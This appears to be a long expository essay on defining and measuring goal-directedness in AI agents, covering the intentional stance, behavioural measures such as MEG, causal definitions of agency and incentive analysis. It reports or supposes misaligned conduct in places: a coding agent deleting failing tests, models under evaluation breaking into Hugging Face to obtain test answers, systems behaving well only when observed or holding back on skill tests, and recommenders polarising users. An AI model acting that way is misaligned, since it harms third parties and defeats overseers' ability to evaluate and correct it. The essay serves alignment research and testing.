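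The test suits software because engineers can rerun a program with one thing changed. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing, and someone suggests it did so because its goal was to have every test pass. The engineers can give it the goal of reporting failures instead and see whether it leaves the test alone. They can also keep the original goal and see whether it deletes failing tests in another project. If it deletes the test whatever its goal, or only when the test file has a particular name, the explanation is wrong. One weakness is that engineers usually try to change the goal by changing the instructions, and the agent may not adopt the goal they wrote down.

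Passing the test does not make something an agent. Turning a thermostat's dial changes when the heater comes on, and the same setting has the same effect in another room, so the set temperature makes a difference in List's sense. The test can show that a goal affects what a system does, but only once there is some other reason to think the system has goals.

### Whether language models have beliefs

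The intentional stance involves attributing beliefs as well as goals to a system, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls the view that they do inflationism and the view that they don't deflationism. Deflationists can point out that training rewards a model for predicting text, not for believing what is true, and that the same model may give different answers to different users.

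List takes his reply from Levinstein and Herrmann, who argued in 2025 that beliefs may help a model predict text. Something like an accurate map, for example, helps a model continue a passage about travelling from Prague to Toronto. Training that rewards only prediction could therefore produce internal states that function as beliefs, and whether it has done so is, in their words, "largely an empirical matter". List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found in 2023 that language models had learned representations of places and dates that held up when the wording of the prompt changed.

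This reply shows that a language model could have beliefs, but not that its output expresses them. Given the opening of a flat-earther's pamphlet, a bare language model will continue arguing that the earth is flat, even if it represents the earth's shape correctly. The beliefs of the pamphlet's imagined author are more useful for predicting the text than the network's own beliefs. *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things*, an essay on taking the intentional stance towards language models, lists several things to which one might apply the stance, including a single chat and the model considered as a predictor or a simulator.

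A better test of what a model in an agent loop believes is whether the belief predicts its actions, not whether the model reports it when asked. Suppose the model says that a shop closes at five and then schedules a visit for six. An observer who assumed it believed the shop closed at five would have made the wrong prediction. If it schedules an earlier visit, or finds another shop that stays open later, that belief explains both what it said and what it did.

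### Describing the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). People soon began to argue about how to describe this. Experts asked how the agent had rationalised its behaviour, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account in "plain English", which the consciousness researcher Anil Seth called "dangerously misleading" for using human language about technical systems. Seth still agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that testing had to improve, as Hurley records in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (2026).

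Levine defends saying that the agents adopted a goal. He accepts that calculators and compilers have no goals of their own, but he observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. He also thinks that people who object to such language deserve definitions precise enough to measure a system's goals and beliefs, or to show that it has none.

In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, Salvaggio (2026) often asks what a model is trying to do and finds the question useful, but he objects to people who stop there. One of his examples is Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who thought the models had acted as part of a general strategy to understand how they would be graded. Salvaggio would also ask how competition between companies had shaped the models. He thinks the design stance shows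 where the "trying" came from, and that leaving it out hides the decisions of the system's builders.

Levine and Salvaggio are largely answering different questions. Levine asks what the agents were doing and what they would do next, while Salvaggio asks why they were like that. But the design stance, as Dennett defines it, would not have predicted the break-in, because taking that stance means assuming a system will behave as its makers intended, and OpenAI did not intend a break-in at another company. Salvaggio partly concedes this. He says a strict design stance wrongly treats language models as completely predictable, and that designers don't control every output but do set the conditions under which a model may act.

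His warning does apply to one detail of Levine's description, the claim that the goal came from another AI agent and not from any human. That may be true of the goal's immediate source, but a reader could easily take it to mean that no human decision was involved, when people chose how to train the models and run the evaluation.

Even writers who describe the agents as having goals differ on what the goal was. Levine says it was to hack Hugging Face, while Fortune describes a plot to steal the answers to the test that the models were taking. Both could be correct if the break-in was a means to the answers, but the two descriptions predict different behaviour in other circumstances. If the agents had already had the answers, they would still have attacked Hugging Face if hacking it was their goal, but not if they only wanted the answers. List's test requires comparing behaviour across such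 circumstances, which a single incident does not allow.

### Alignment as predicting and correcting what a system is trying to do

If an agent is any system best predicted by its beliefs and goals, aligning it means working out what it is trying to do, predicting what it will do in new situations, and correcting it if the predicted behavior is bad. The right correction depends on whether the problem is in the system's beliefs or its goals. A better map can fix a drone's false belief about an address, but if the drone has a harmful goal, the goal has to change. Researchers have begun to develop formal measures of goal-directedness based on this approach.

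The main weakness of this definition is that ordinary behaviour may not distinguish between goals that would lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose one observer says that an AI assistant wants to help its users, and another says that it wants them to give it high ratings. The two descriptions make the same predictions wherever users can judge the quality of the work, so even ten thousand good answers there would support both equally. The predictions differ when a user would be happier with a wrong answer and could not detect the error. Developers therefore need to test the assistant in situations where the predictions differ, but some of these, such as one in which it could seize power, are too dangerous to set up for real.

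Such tests may not show that one description predicts best. The assistant might flatter users about their essays but tell them unwelcome truths about their health, so each description would fail in some cases. Dennett allows that there may then be no fact about which goal it has. If he is right, developers would have no single wrong goal to replace, and would have to correct the behaviour situation by situation.

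The choice of stance also affects where people look for responsibility. Someone who explains a failure by the system's goals will tend to try to fix the system, by retraining it or restricting what it can do. Someone who takes the design stance will ask what the company rewarded in training, how it tested the system and what access it allowed. Salvaggio argues that talking only about a system's goals shifts accountability from the company to the machine, and encourages governments to regulate products but not companies' conduct.

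This is a fair warning about rhetoric, but saying that a system has a goal does not logically excuse anyone. Someone who trains a dog to attack is responsible for the bite, even though the dog wanted to bite.

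## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Dennett counts something as an agent if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well, but he gives no numerical threshold. Several groups of researchers have tried to supply one by calculating what a system would do if it had a certain goal and comparing this with what it actually does.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A *device* description gives a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An *agent* description gives a function that the system optimises, and the observer works out which actions would optimise it.

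1. List the possible devices and give each a weight. Each device assigns a probability to the observed behaviour, and the weighted average is P(behaviour | device).
2. List the possible goals and weight them too. For each goal, work out the best action in every situation, and assume that the system usually takes it but sometimes errs. The weighted average is P(behaviour | agent).
3. Assume that the system is equally likely to be a device or an agent.
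4. Apply Bayes's rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

In the most general version, each extra bit in a description's length halves its weight, so simple rules and simple goals start with more weight than complex ones. This is why a system that merely reacts can still count as an agent. A neural network may play Go well by mapping each position directly to a move, without search. Describing it as a device takes a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple, so Orseau and colleagues place it on the boundary between device and agent.

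The method was tested on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The balloons were the possible goals. A device could react only to what was in front of it and its own last move. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to a path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
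| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by more than 900 to 1. The method classifies even the clumsy route to the blue balloon as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. It classifies a path that turned at every wall as a device's, although one could say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. It assigns the random path a 92% probability of being a device's, but only because it compares only two descriptions and both fit badly.

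Orseau and colleagues classified the path that changed direction as an agent's only because they had included agents that switch goals. Without those agents, the figure for the agent description rose to 92.1 and the device description scored better. A system can therefore be classified as a device because the observer didn't consider the right kind of agent.

A made-up example, simpler than the paper's, shows how the calculation works. A robot stands on a grid facing east, and there is one lamp in each of the four directions. If it is a device, it repeats its last move 97% of the time and makes each of the other three moves 1% of the time. If a wall blocks that move, it picks one of the other three at random. If it is an agent, its goal is to reach one of the four lamps, each with probability ¼. It makes the best move toward that lamp 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the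 time.

Suppose the east lamp is four squares away and the robot moves east four times. The device description gives this a probability of 0.97⁴, or about 0.885. The agent description gives it ¼ × 0.97⁴, or about 0.221, since the other three goals add almost nothing. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore 0.221 / (0.221 + 0.885), or 20%. The agent description does worse because it predicts each move no better than the device description does, and it also has to divide its probability among four possible goals.

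Now suppose the east lamp is only two squares away, but a wall fills the square in between and stretches far to the south. The robot takes the shortest route, which is north, east, east, south. The agent description again gives this route a probability of about 0.221. The device description gives it ⅓ × 0.01 × 0.97 × 0.01, or about 0.00003, because under that description the robot rarely changes direction, and this route turns twice. The odds are now about 6,800 to 1 that the robot is an agent.

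This verdict depends on which devices the observer considered. Suppose half the weight on devices goes to a rule that turns left at a wall and then follows the wall round. That rule produces the same detour, so the probability under the device description rises to about 0.44, and the device is now favoured by two to one. The observer could tell the two apart by moving the lamp, which would make no difference to a wall-follower. The choice of devices also explains why a straight run favoured the device here but the agent in the balloon trial. Orseau and colleagues' device description gave all four moves a probability of ¼ in each new situation, so it did not initially favour a straight run and had to learn the rule from the path.

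### How much a goal improves prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, rather than classifying a system as either an agent or a device. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a given goal than by assuming it acts at random.

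This requires a model of how a system pursues a goal imperfectly. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume as little as possible beyond the goal. For a single decision, the probability of action d in situation s is then

π_β(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U | d′, s])

where U is the utility function, E[U | d, s] is the utility one expects from taking d in s, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β measures how rational the system is. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. MEG uses whichever β predicts the behaviour best:

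MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the average is over what the system actually does. If it makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and walks towards it 80% of the time. With the best β, the predicted probability of this is also 80%, and the average log-probability of the predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing scores ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

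That maximum grows with the number and variety of decisions, so a chess engine can score far higher over a long game than the mouse can in one step, without being any more single-minded. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal. Reaching an easy goal is weak evidence, because many kinds of behaviour would reach it. They show this in a windy grid world with a cliff, using policies that were optimal for goals of different sizes. MEG was 37.8 when the goal was a single square and between 16.8 and 21.4 when it covered two to four squares.

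In another version, the algorithm had to find the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. This time the score stayed above 32 however large the goal was. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal, so a utility function that rewarded only the nearest squares predicted its behaviour better than the one the policy was optimal for. The best-fitting goal was narrower than the real one, and would have given wrong predictions if something had blocked those squares.

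The observer also has to decide which variables the goal might concern. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, which is the same triviality problem that the utility account has. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by measuring goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up. For this reason they see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. If a bare language model's text affects nothing else, its MEG for anything beyond the text is zero, because a system cannot be goal-directed towards what it cannot influence. In an agent loop, the same network can change files and test results, so its MEG for those can be above zero. The observer can also score a group of models as a single system, though the group's maximum will be higher than any member's simply because it makes more decisions.

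MEG cannot always distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through what it does to the world tomorrow, it will score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. Testers therefore don't have to wait a week for evidence of a goal, but they may mistake an intermediate goal for the system's final one. The Hugging Face break-in left the same uncertainty.

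### Separating effort from ability

A clumsy system can be devoted to its goal and still behave almost at random. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved if it had fully used its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, and the model's abilities would allow 18 cm. If it builds a 17 cm tower, its goal-directedness is ⅔. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

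Everitt and colleagues used four tasks with three to five simulated blocks:

- measuring blocks with a noisy instrument and stacking the two tallest;
- dividing blocks of known heights into two towers as equal as possible;
- planning two equal towers and building them, while a fifth of actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted;
- doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

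The researchers estimated what a model could achieve by testing each skill separately, for example by asking it only to find the height of one block, and then simulating how well a model with those skills would do on the whole task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task thirty times.

No model was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead with a poor pair of towers instead. GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when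 it also had to plan. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below its ability.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they managed the whole task themselves, so long conversations were not the main cause of the shortfall either. But the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish quickly, so a model that skimped on measurements may have been pursuing brevity rather than lacking goal-directedness.

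These models are now old, and the tests excluded reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's responses. A newer study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before acting, on text mazes where it had to reach a goal square. It made the best move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on habits such as always moving right.

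The model did sometimes go for keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. Before drawing conclusions about its goals, we would want to know whether it would give up anything important for a key, as the chest-opening agent did, or was merely distracted.

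Another newer approach tests whether a goal persists. *Defining AI Agents* describes a protocol that Chiappetta and Mahari proposed in 2026. The protocol scores how stable a system's goal stays under ambiguous instructions and under attempts to redirect the system. A system that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect scores only one level above a system that merely reacts.

The best-known measure of AI agents, the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, measures how long a task a system can complete about half the time, rather than how goal-directed it is. Levine reports that on software tasks this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently. A long horizon does require some persistence, since a system that gives up partway through a long task fails it. But each task specifies the goal, so the results don't show what a system would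 pursue if left to choose, or which rules it would break while pursuing a goal. Two systems with the same horizon could differ completely in both. Goal-directedness also doesn't require a long horizon on software tasks, since a chess engine pursues checkmate relentlessly but would have a horizon of zero on them.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

All these methods assume something about how a system turns its goal into action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot justify such assumptions. They describe a system as a reward function R and a *planner* p that turns R into a policy π = p(R). The planner includes the system's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R.

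Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because some planner (a rule for turning reward functions into policies) produces that policy whatever the reward. A chess player who wins nearly every game may want to win and choose her moves well. She may instead want to lose and always choose the worst move for that purpose, or she may want nothing and just make these moves. All three descriptions predict the same moves in every possible game, so watching more games can't show which is correct.

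Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest description of behaviour does not help identify the goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols, so "she wants to lose and is perfectly bad at it" is about as simple as the sensible description. The description without any goal is close to the simplest possible, because it contains little more than the policy, which every other description must also reproduce. A sensible description of a real person is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail, including, for example, why seeing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it, and their results also assume a reasonable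 choice of programming language.

MEG has the same ambiguity. Because β can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the first mouse's score a minus sign, but the sign shows only that the mouse did worse than chance. To conclude that it dislikes cheese, one has to assume that it isn't just very bad at getting what it wants.

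False beliefs create a similar problem, since the drone might have a bad map or a bad goal. Even an observer who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict what it will do somewhere new. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI knows that treatment A works for 40% of its current patients and treatment B for 60%, so it prefers B. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The AI's world model might predict that B will work for 80% of these patients and A for 20%, or that B will work for 40% and A for 80%. Both models fit everything the AI has seen and done, but with the second it would switch to A.

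The same paper also shows that an observer can sometimes prove from the AI's behaviour that it will not choose a certain treatment, if the new circumstances were already common among the earlier patients. That could be enough for safety if the excluded treatment is the dangerous one. But the proof assumes that the AI is competent and that the observer knows what it is trying to maximise.

Goal inference is therefore still possible despite underdetermination, but the result depends on assumptions from elsewhere. People infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree, because they share assumptions about what people want and which mistakes they make. Those assumptions may be wrong for an AI. Watching a system in enough different environments can in principle reveal its goal if it always acts optimally, but no existing language model does. Everitt and colleagues' separate skill tests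 offer a more practical way to learn about the planner, but they work only if the model does its best on them. A model that held back equally on the skill tests and on the full task would seem to be using all its abilities.

### Alignment as testing and goal inference

With measures like these, testers can use experiments and statistical inference to work out what a system is trying to do. They may not have to guess the goal exactly. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences. Testers could check whether its choices are easier to predict assuming it cares what users come to prefer, even if they don't know which preferences it favours.

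A higher goal-directedness score is not always better. A developer wants an assistant that works hard at its task, but Everitt and colleagues point out that excessive goal-directedness would lead a system to use unethical means. Someone who is supposed to make money without committing fraud, for example, has to be willing to forgo the money that fraud would bring. A tester therefore needs to know both how hard a system pursues a goal and what it will refuse to do to achieve it. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures how often language model agents break a policy to take a useful shortcut in realistic working environments. Most earlier tests in such environments measured agents' capabilities rather than their tendencies.

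The main worry with this approach is that a system may behave well only when someone is observing it. A harmful system that always recognises a test will pass as reliably as a helpful one, so no number of tests can distinguish them. MEG has the same limitation, because it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations that the data cover.

How much a test can show therefore depends on how often the system mistakes it for real use. Suppose a harmful system misbehaves whenever it makes that mistake. 500 tests have a 99% chance of exposing it if it mistakes one test in a hundred for real use, but only a 0.5% chance if it mistakes one in 100,000. Making tests more realistic may then help more than adding more of the same kind. Developers can also monitor real use, which gives the system fewer chances to act differently unobserved. But they cannot check everything a widely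 used system does, and a capable one might learn which actions nobody checks.

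## Agents as systems that adapt when the effects of their actions change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. The measures so far start instead from what a system actually does. A firm qualifies as an agent under this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not qualify, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

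An observer who saw only the blocked pipe could describe the rock as minimising the flow of water, and the description would fit perfectly. Kenton and colleagues think Orseau's comparison of agents with devices can go wrong in this way, because it considers only what a system does. The comparison is also of little use when a system makes a single choice between two options, because no description of such a policy is much shorter than the policy itself. Under the causal definition, even a system that makes one yes-or-no choice can count as an agent, provided that it would choose the other option if the effects of the two were swapped.

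### The rewired thermostat

Levine tests a thermostat by connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder. The thermostat keeps following the same rule even though the rule now has the opposite effect, so the thermostat is not an agent under the causal definition.

If the thermostat's designers had known about the air conditioner, they would have built the thermostat to switch on when the room was too warm. The thermostat and its designers together adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count the combined system as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy does not adapt once training ends. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness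 from the process that created them.

Whether a system counts as an agent then depends on where one draws its boundary. A plumber who chose a rock to block a pipe would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together are an agent too. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead ignores how a system came about and asks whether one can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about a decision problem with hidden facts. A thermostat that formed by chance would then get the same verdict as an identical one from a factory.

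The boundary also matters for the bacterium. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* that adaptation happens on different timescales. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur. If a chemical that bacteria swim towards became poisonous, an individual would probably keep swimming towards it, but over many generations the population might come to avoid it. The individual would then resemble the thermostat alone, and the evolving population would resemble the thermostat with its designers.

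A chess engine that searches through moves would play differently if someone gave it new rules. A network that maps each position directly to a move would need retraining to adapt, so it is not an agent by itself, although Orseau's method could classify it as one.

If nothing happens as a result of a bare language model's text, the model has no effects to adapt to. In an agent loop, the same network can adapt without retraining. For example, if its instructions explain that the "delete" command now only archives files, it can look for another way to free disk space. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), which bases its definition of agency on Kenton's, calls this contextual adaptation. A deployed language model can therefore be an agent even if its weights are frozen.

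The test is fair only if the system can find out about the change, because even a person will press the wrong switch if someone has secretly swapped the wires. An experimenter can tell a person about the swap, or let a mouse learn about it over repeated trials. Neither is possible with the thermostat, because it senses only the temperature and cannot learn what its output does.

### Finding decisions and goals by intervention

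Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure, which they illustrate with a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, the probability is 30%.

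A causal graph of this situation has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism node* for each of these variables, representing the rule that determines the variable from its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, for the position it is how slippery the ice is, and for getting the cheese it is where the cheese usually lies. Moving the cheese to the left in most trials changes the last of these mechanisms and gives the mouse a chance to learn, while moving it once, after the mouse has chosen, doesn't change any mechanism.

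If the cheese is now on the left 90% of the time, going left succeeds 70% of the time, and the mouse changes its policy. It would also change its policy if the ice made it slip 75% of the time. So the graph gets two more arrows, from the mechanisms of the cheese and the ice to the mouse's policy. These run backwards relative to the ordinary arrows, because the mouse chooses its action for what will happen later.

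The full procedure is as follows.

1. For every pair of nodes, vary one while holding everything except the other fixed. If the other responds, draw an arrow to it.
2. Take each arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V. Stop W from affecting anything else, and check whether V's mechanism still responds. If it does, W matters for its own sake.
3. Stop V from affecting anything else, and check again. If the response disappears, V was adapting for the sake of its effects.
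4. If the arrow passes both checks, label V a decision and W a goal. Decisions and goals linked by such arrows belong to the same agent.

Suppose the experimenters make the cheese equally likely to appear wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means to getting the cheese. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so there are no further effects to remove, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is. But if the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. The choice is therefore a decision, and the cheese is its goal. Intervention can separate ends from means, which the behavioural measure MEG could not always do.

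Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under several assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and not switch policies without a reason. The experimenters must be able to replace any mechanism with any other. The proof also assumes that only decisions adapt in the way the procedure looks for, so it does not independently show that everything that adapts this way is an agent.

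The answer also depends on which variables the experimenters include. If they left the cheese out of the graph, the procedure would label the mouse's position as its goal.

A group of language models with one shared goal raises a different problem, because the procedure would identify the group as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake in a similar case, where a person and a robot assistant share a goal. Treating the group as a single agent may be more useful for predicting what it will do, but it doesn't help someone decide which member to retrain.

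### What an agent must know in order to adapt

A system that copes with many changes has to know a good deal about its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a precise version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

In their setting, an agent observes some facts about its environment and makes a decision, and its utility depends on both the decision and the environment. Experimenters know the utility function. They can intervene on any variable in the environment, for example by fixing its value or hiding it from the agent, and they can also choose between interventions at random. The agent knows which intervention σ they have chosen, and responds with a policy π_σ. Its *regret* is the difference between the expected utility of the best possible policy, π*_σ, and that of its own. Suppose that this is never more than δ:

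E[U | π*_σ] − E[U | π_σ] ≤ δ for every intervention σ

For almost all environments of this kind, the agent's policies then determine an approximate causal model. For each variable v that influences the utility, the model's probability P′ is close to the true probability P:

|P′(v | direct causes of v) − P(v | direct causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

The bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. So, except in finely balanced environments, an agent that always chooses optimally determines the causal model exactly, including causes it never observes. An environment is finely balanced if, for example, a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average. If the agent makes mistakes, weak causal connections may be impossible to recover.

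Levine explains the idea behind the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable decides which one works. Suppose, for example, that a disease has two forms. Treatment A cures a fraction a of patients with the first form, treatment B cures a fraction b of patients with the second, and neither helps with the other form. The experimenters set the proportion α of patients who have the first form, tell the agent what it is, and watch which treatment it picks. An optimal agent is indifferent when αa = (1 − α)b. If it switches from B to A when α reaches one third, b must be half of a. Each switching point gives one such equation, and the experimenters can solve for the whole model by mixing many interventions.

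Bellot's medical AI, whose past choices fitted two different world models, does not contradict Richens and Everitt's theorem. An observer had seen that AI only with its usual patients, while Richens and Everitt assume that the agent copes with every intervention on every variable, which few real systems do. The theorem also excludes decisions that change the environment on which the utility depends, such as moves in chess and most of what a language model does with tools. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such decisions.

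Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent contains enough information to calculate a causal model. It does not show how or whether the agent represents that model, or that the agent uses the information to plan. For example, a medical system could consist of an enormous table listing the best treatment under every intervention. Someone could calculate the causal model from the table, but the system only looks up entries and never reasons about causes.

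### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem for agents that act over many steps. Their environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always see which state it is in, and it can reach any state from any other. People can give it goals made of up to n sub-goals in a row, including goals that offer a choice between two such sequences. For every one of these goals, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ that satisfies

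|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

whenever n is greater than 1. If P is 30%, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 7 percentage points. An agent with a δ of 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as possible, gives the same guarantee if n is 901. So even an agent that usually fails at very long goals must have learned a lot about its environment.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent has to pull it ten times, and must first commit to a goal, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. When r is 2, "more than 2" is the better bet, with a probability of about 62%, but when r is 3, "at most 3" is better, at about 65%. An observer who sees the agent switch to "at most r" when r reaches 3 can infer that it treats the door as opening about three times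 in ten. More pulls would give a finer estimate.

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent that cares only about the next step can choose optimally without its policy revealing anything about these probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

They also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The theorem guaranteed nothing about the trained agents, because they failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

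The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If an action causes an accident 0.1% of the time, the error bound with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the accident's probability. An agent could stay within that bound while assigning the accident zero probability. Competence at ordinary goals is therefore poor evidence that an agent can predict the risk of unlikely disasters, which are often what its developers most want it to avoid.

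*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes two of the assumptions. It requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals, and it allows the agent to choose at random, as language models commonly do. It also covers agents that see only part of their environment. Different hidden processes can then produce the same observations, so an observer can't in general recover the true probabilities. But an agent that performs well must still remember enough to distinguish situations in which the tests call for clearly different predictions, though not situations that the tests never separate.

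Adapting to a changed environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing a new goal in the same environment. Suppose a lamp and a heater always come on together. An agent can pursue any goal in that room without knowing whether the lamp triggers the heater or the reverse. It needs to know this if someone might disconnect one of them.

These theorems give some reason to doubt how Miehling and colleagues grade language models. Miehling and colleagues credit an autonomous car with a model of what its actions cause, but a language model only with correlations between prompts and responses. A language model that reliably completes long and varied tasks in an agent loop probably needs more than those correlations. The theorems do not strictly prove this, because real computer systems are only partly visible to the language model and keep changing.

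### What a training set-up gives an agent reason to influence

For alignment, the causal account suggests asking which part of any training set-up is the agent, and what that agent has an incentive to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. It can get clicks by showing people what already interests them or, against the designers' wishes, by showing polarising posts that change their opinions and make their clicks easier to predict.

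To separate these two routes, we can imagine a user who sees her ordinary posts but has the opinions she would have formed after weeks of polarising ones. If she would click more, the system can gain from changing her opinions, and Everitt and colleagues say it has an *instrumental control incentive* over them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) states the same test informally, as whether the choice would still matter if the agent could use it to influence the opinions separately from everything else. This analysis shows what the best policy for a given reward would do, but a trained system may have learned a different goal.

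One proposed remedy was to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for real clicks. In the ordinary causal graph, changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward, so the system looks safe. Kenton and colleagues added the mechanism nodes and found a gap in this argument. If engineers built the user model from past clicks, it reflects how people reacted to earlier recommendations. Had people reacted differently, the model would predict different clicks, and training would produce a different recommender. The recommender therefore adapts to how its posts influence people, and Kenton and colleagues interpret this influence as goal-directed.

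Another example in the paper concerns a system's influence on its own reward. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. Together they steer towards high reward, so the system has an incentive to influence the reward. An analyst who treats the critic as the only agent would miss this incentive, because training scores the critic only on the accuracy of its predictions. The procedure identifies the actor and the critic as two agents with different goals, and the incentive appears when the analyst groups them into one. A safety analysis of each part separately could therefore miss what the whole system is trying to do.

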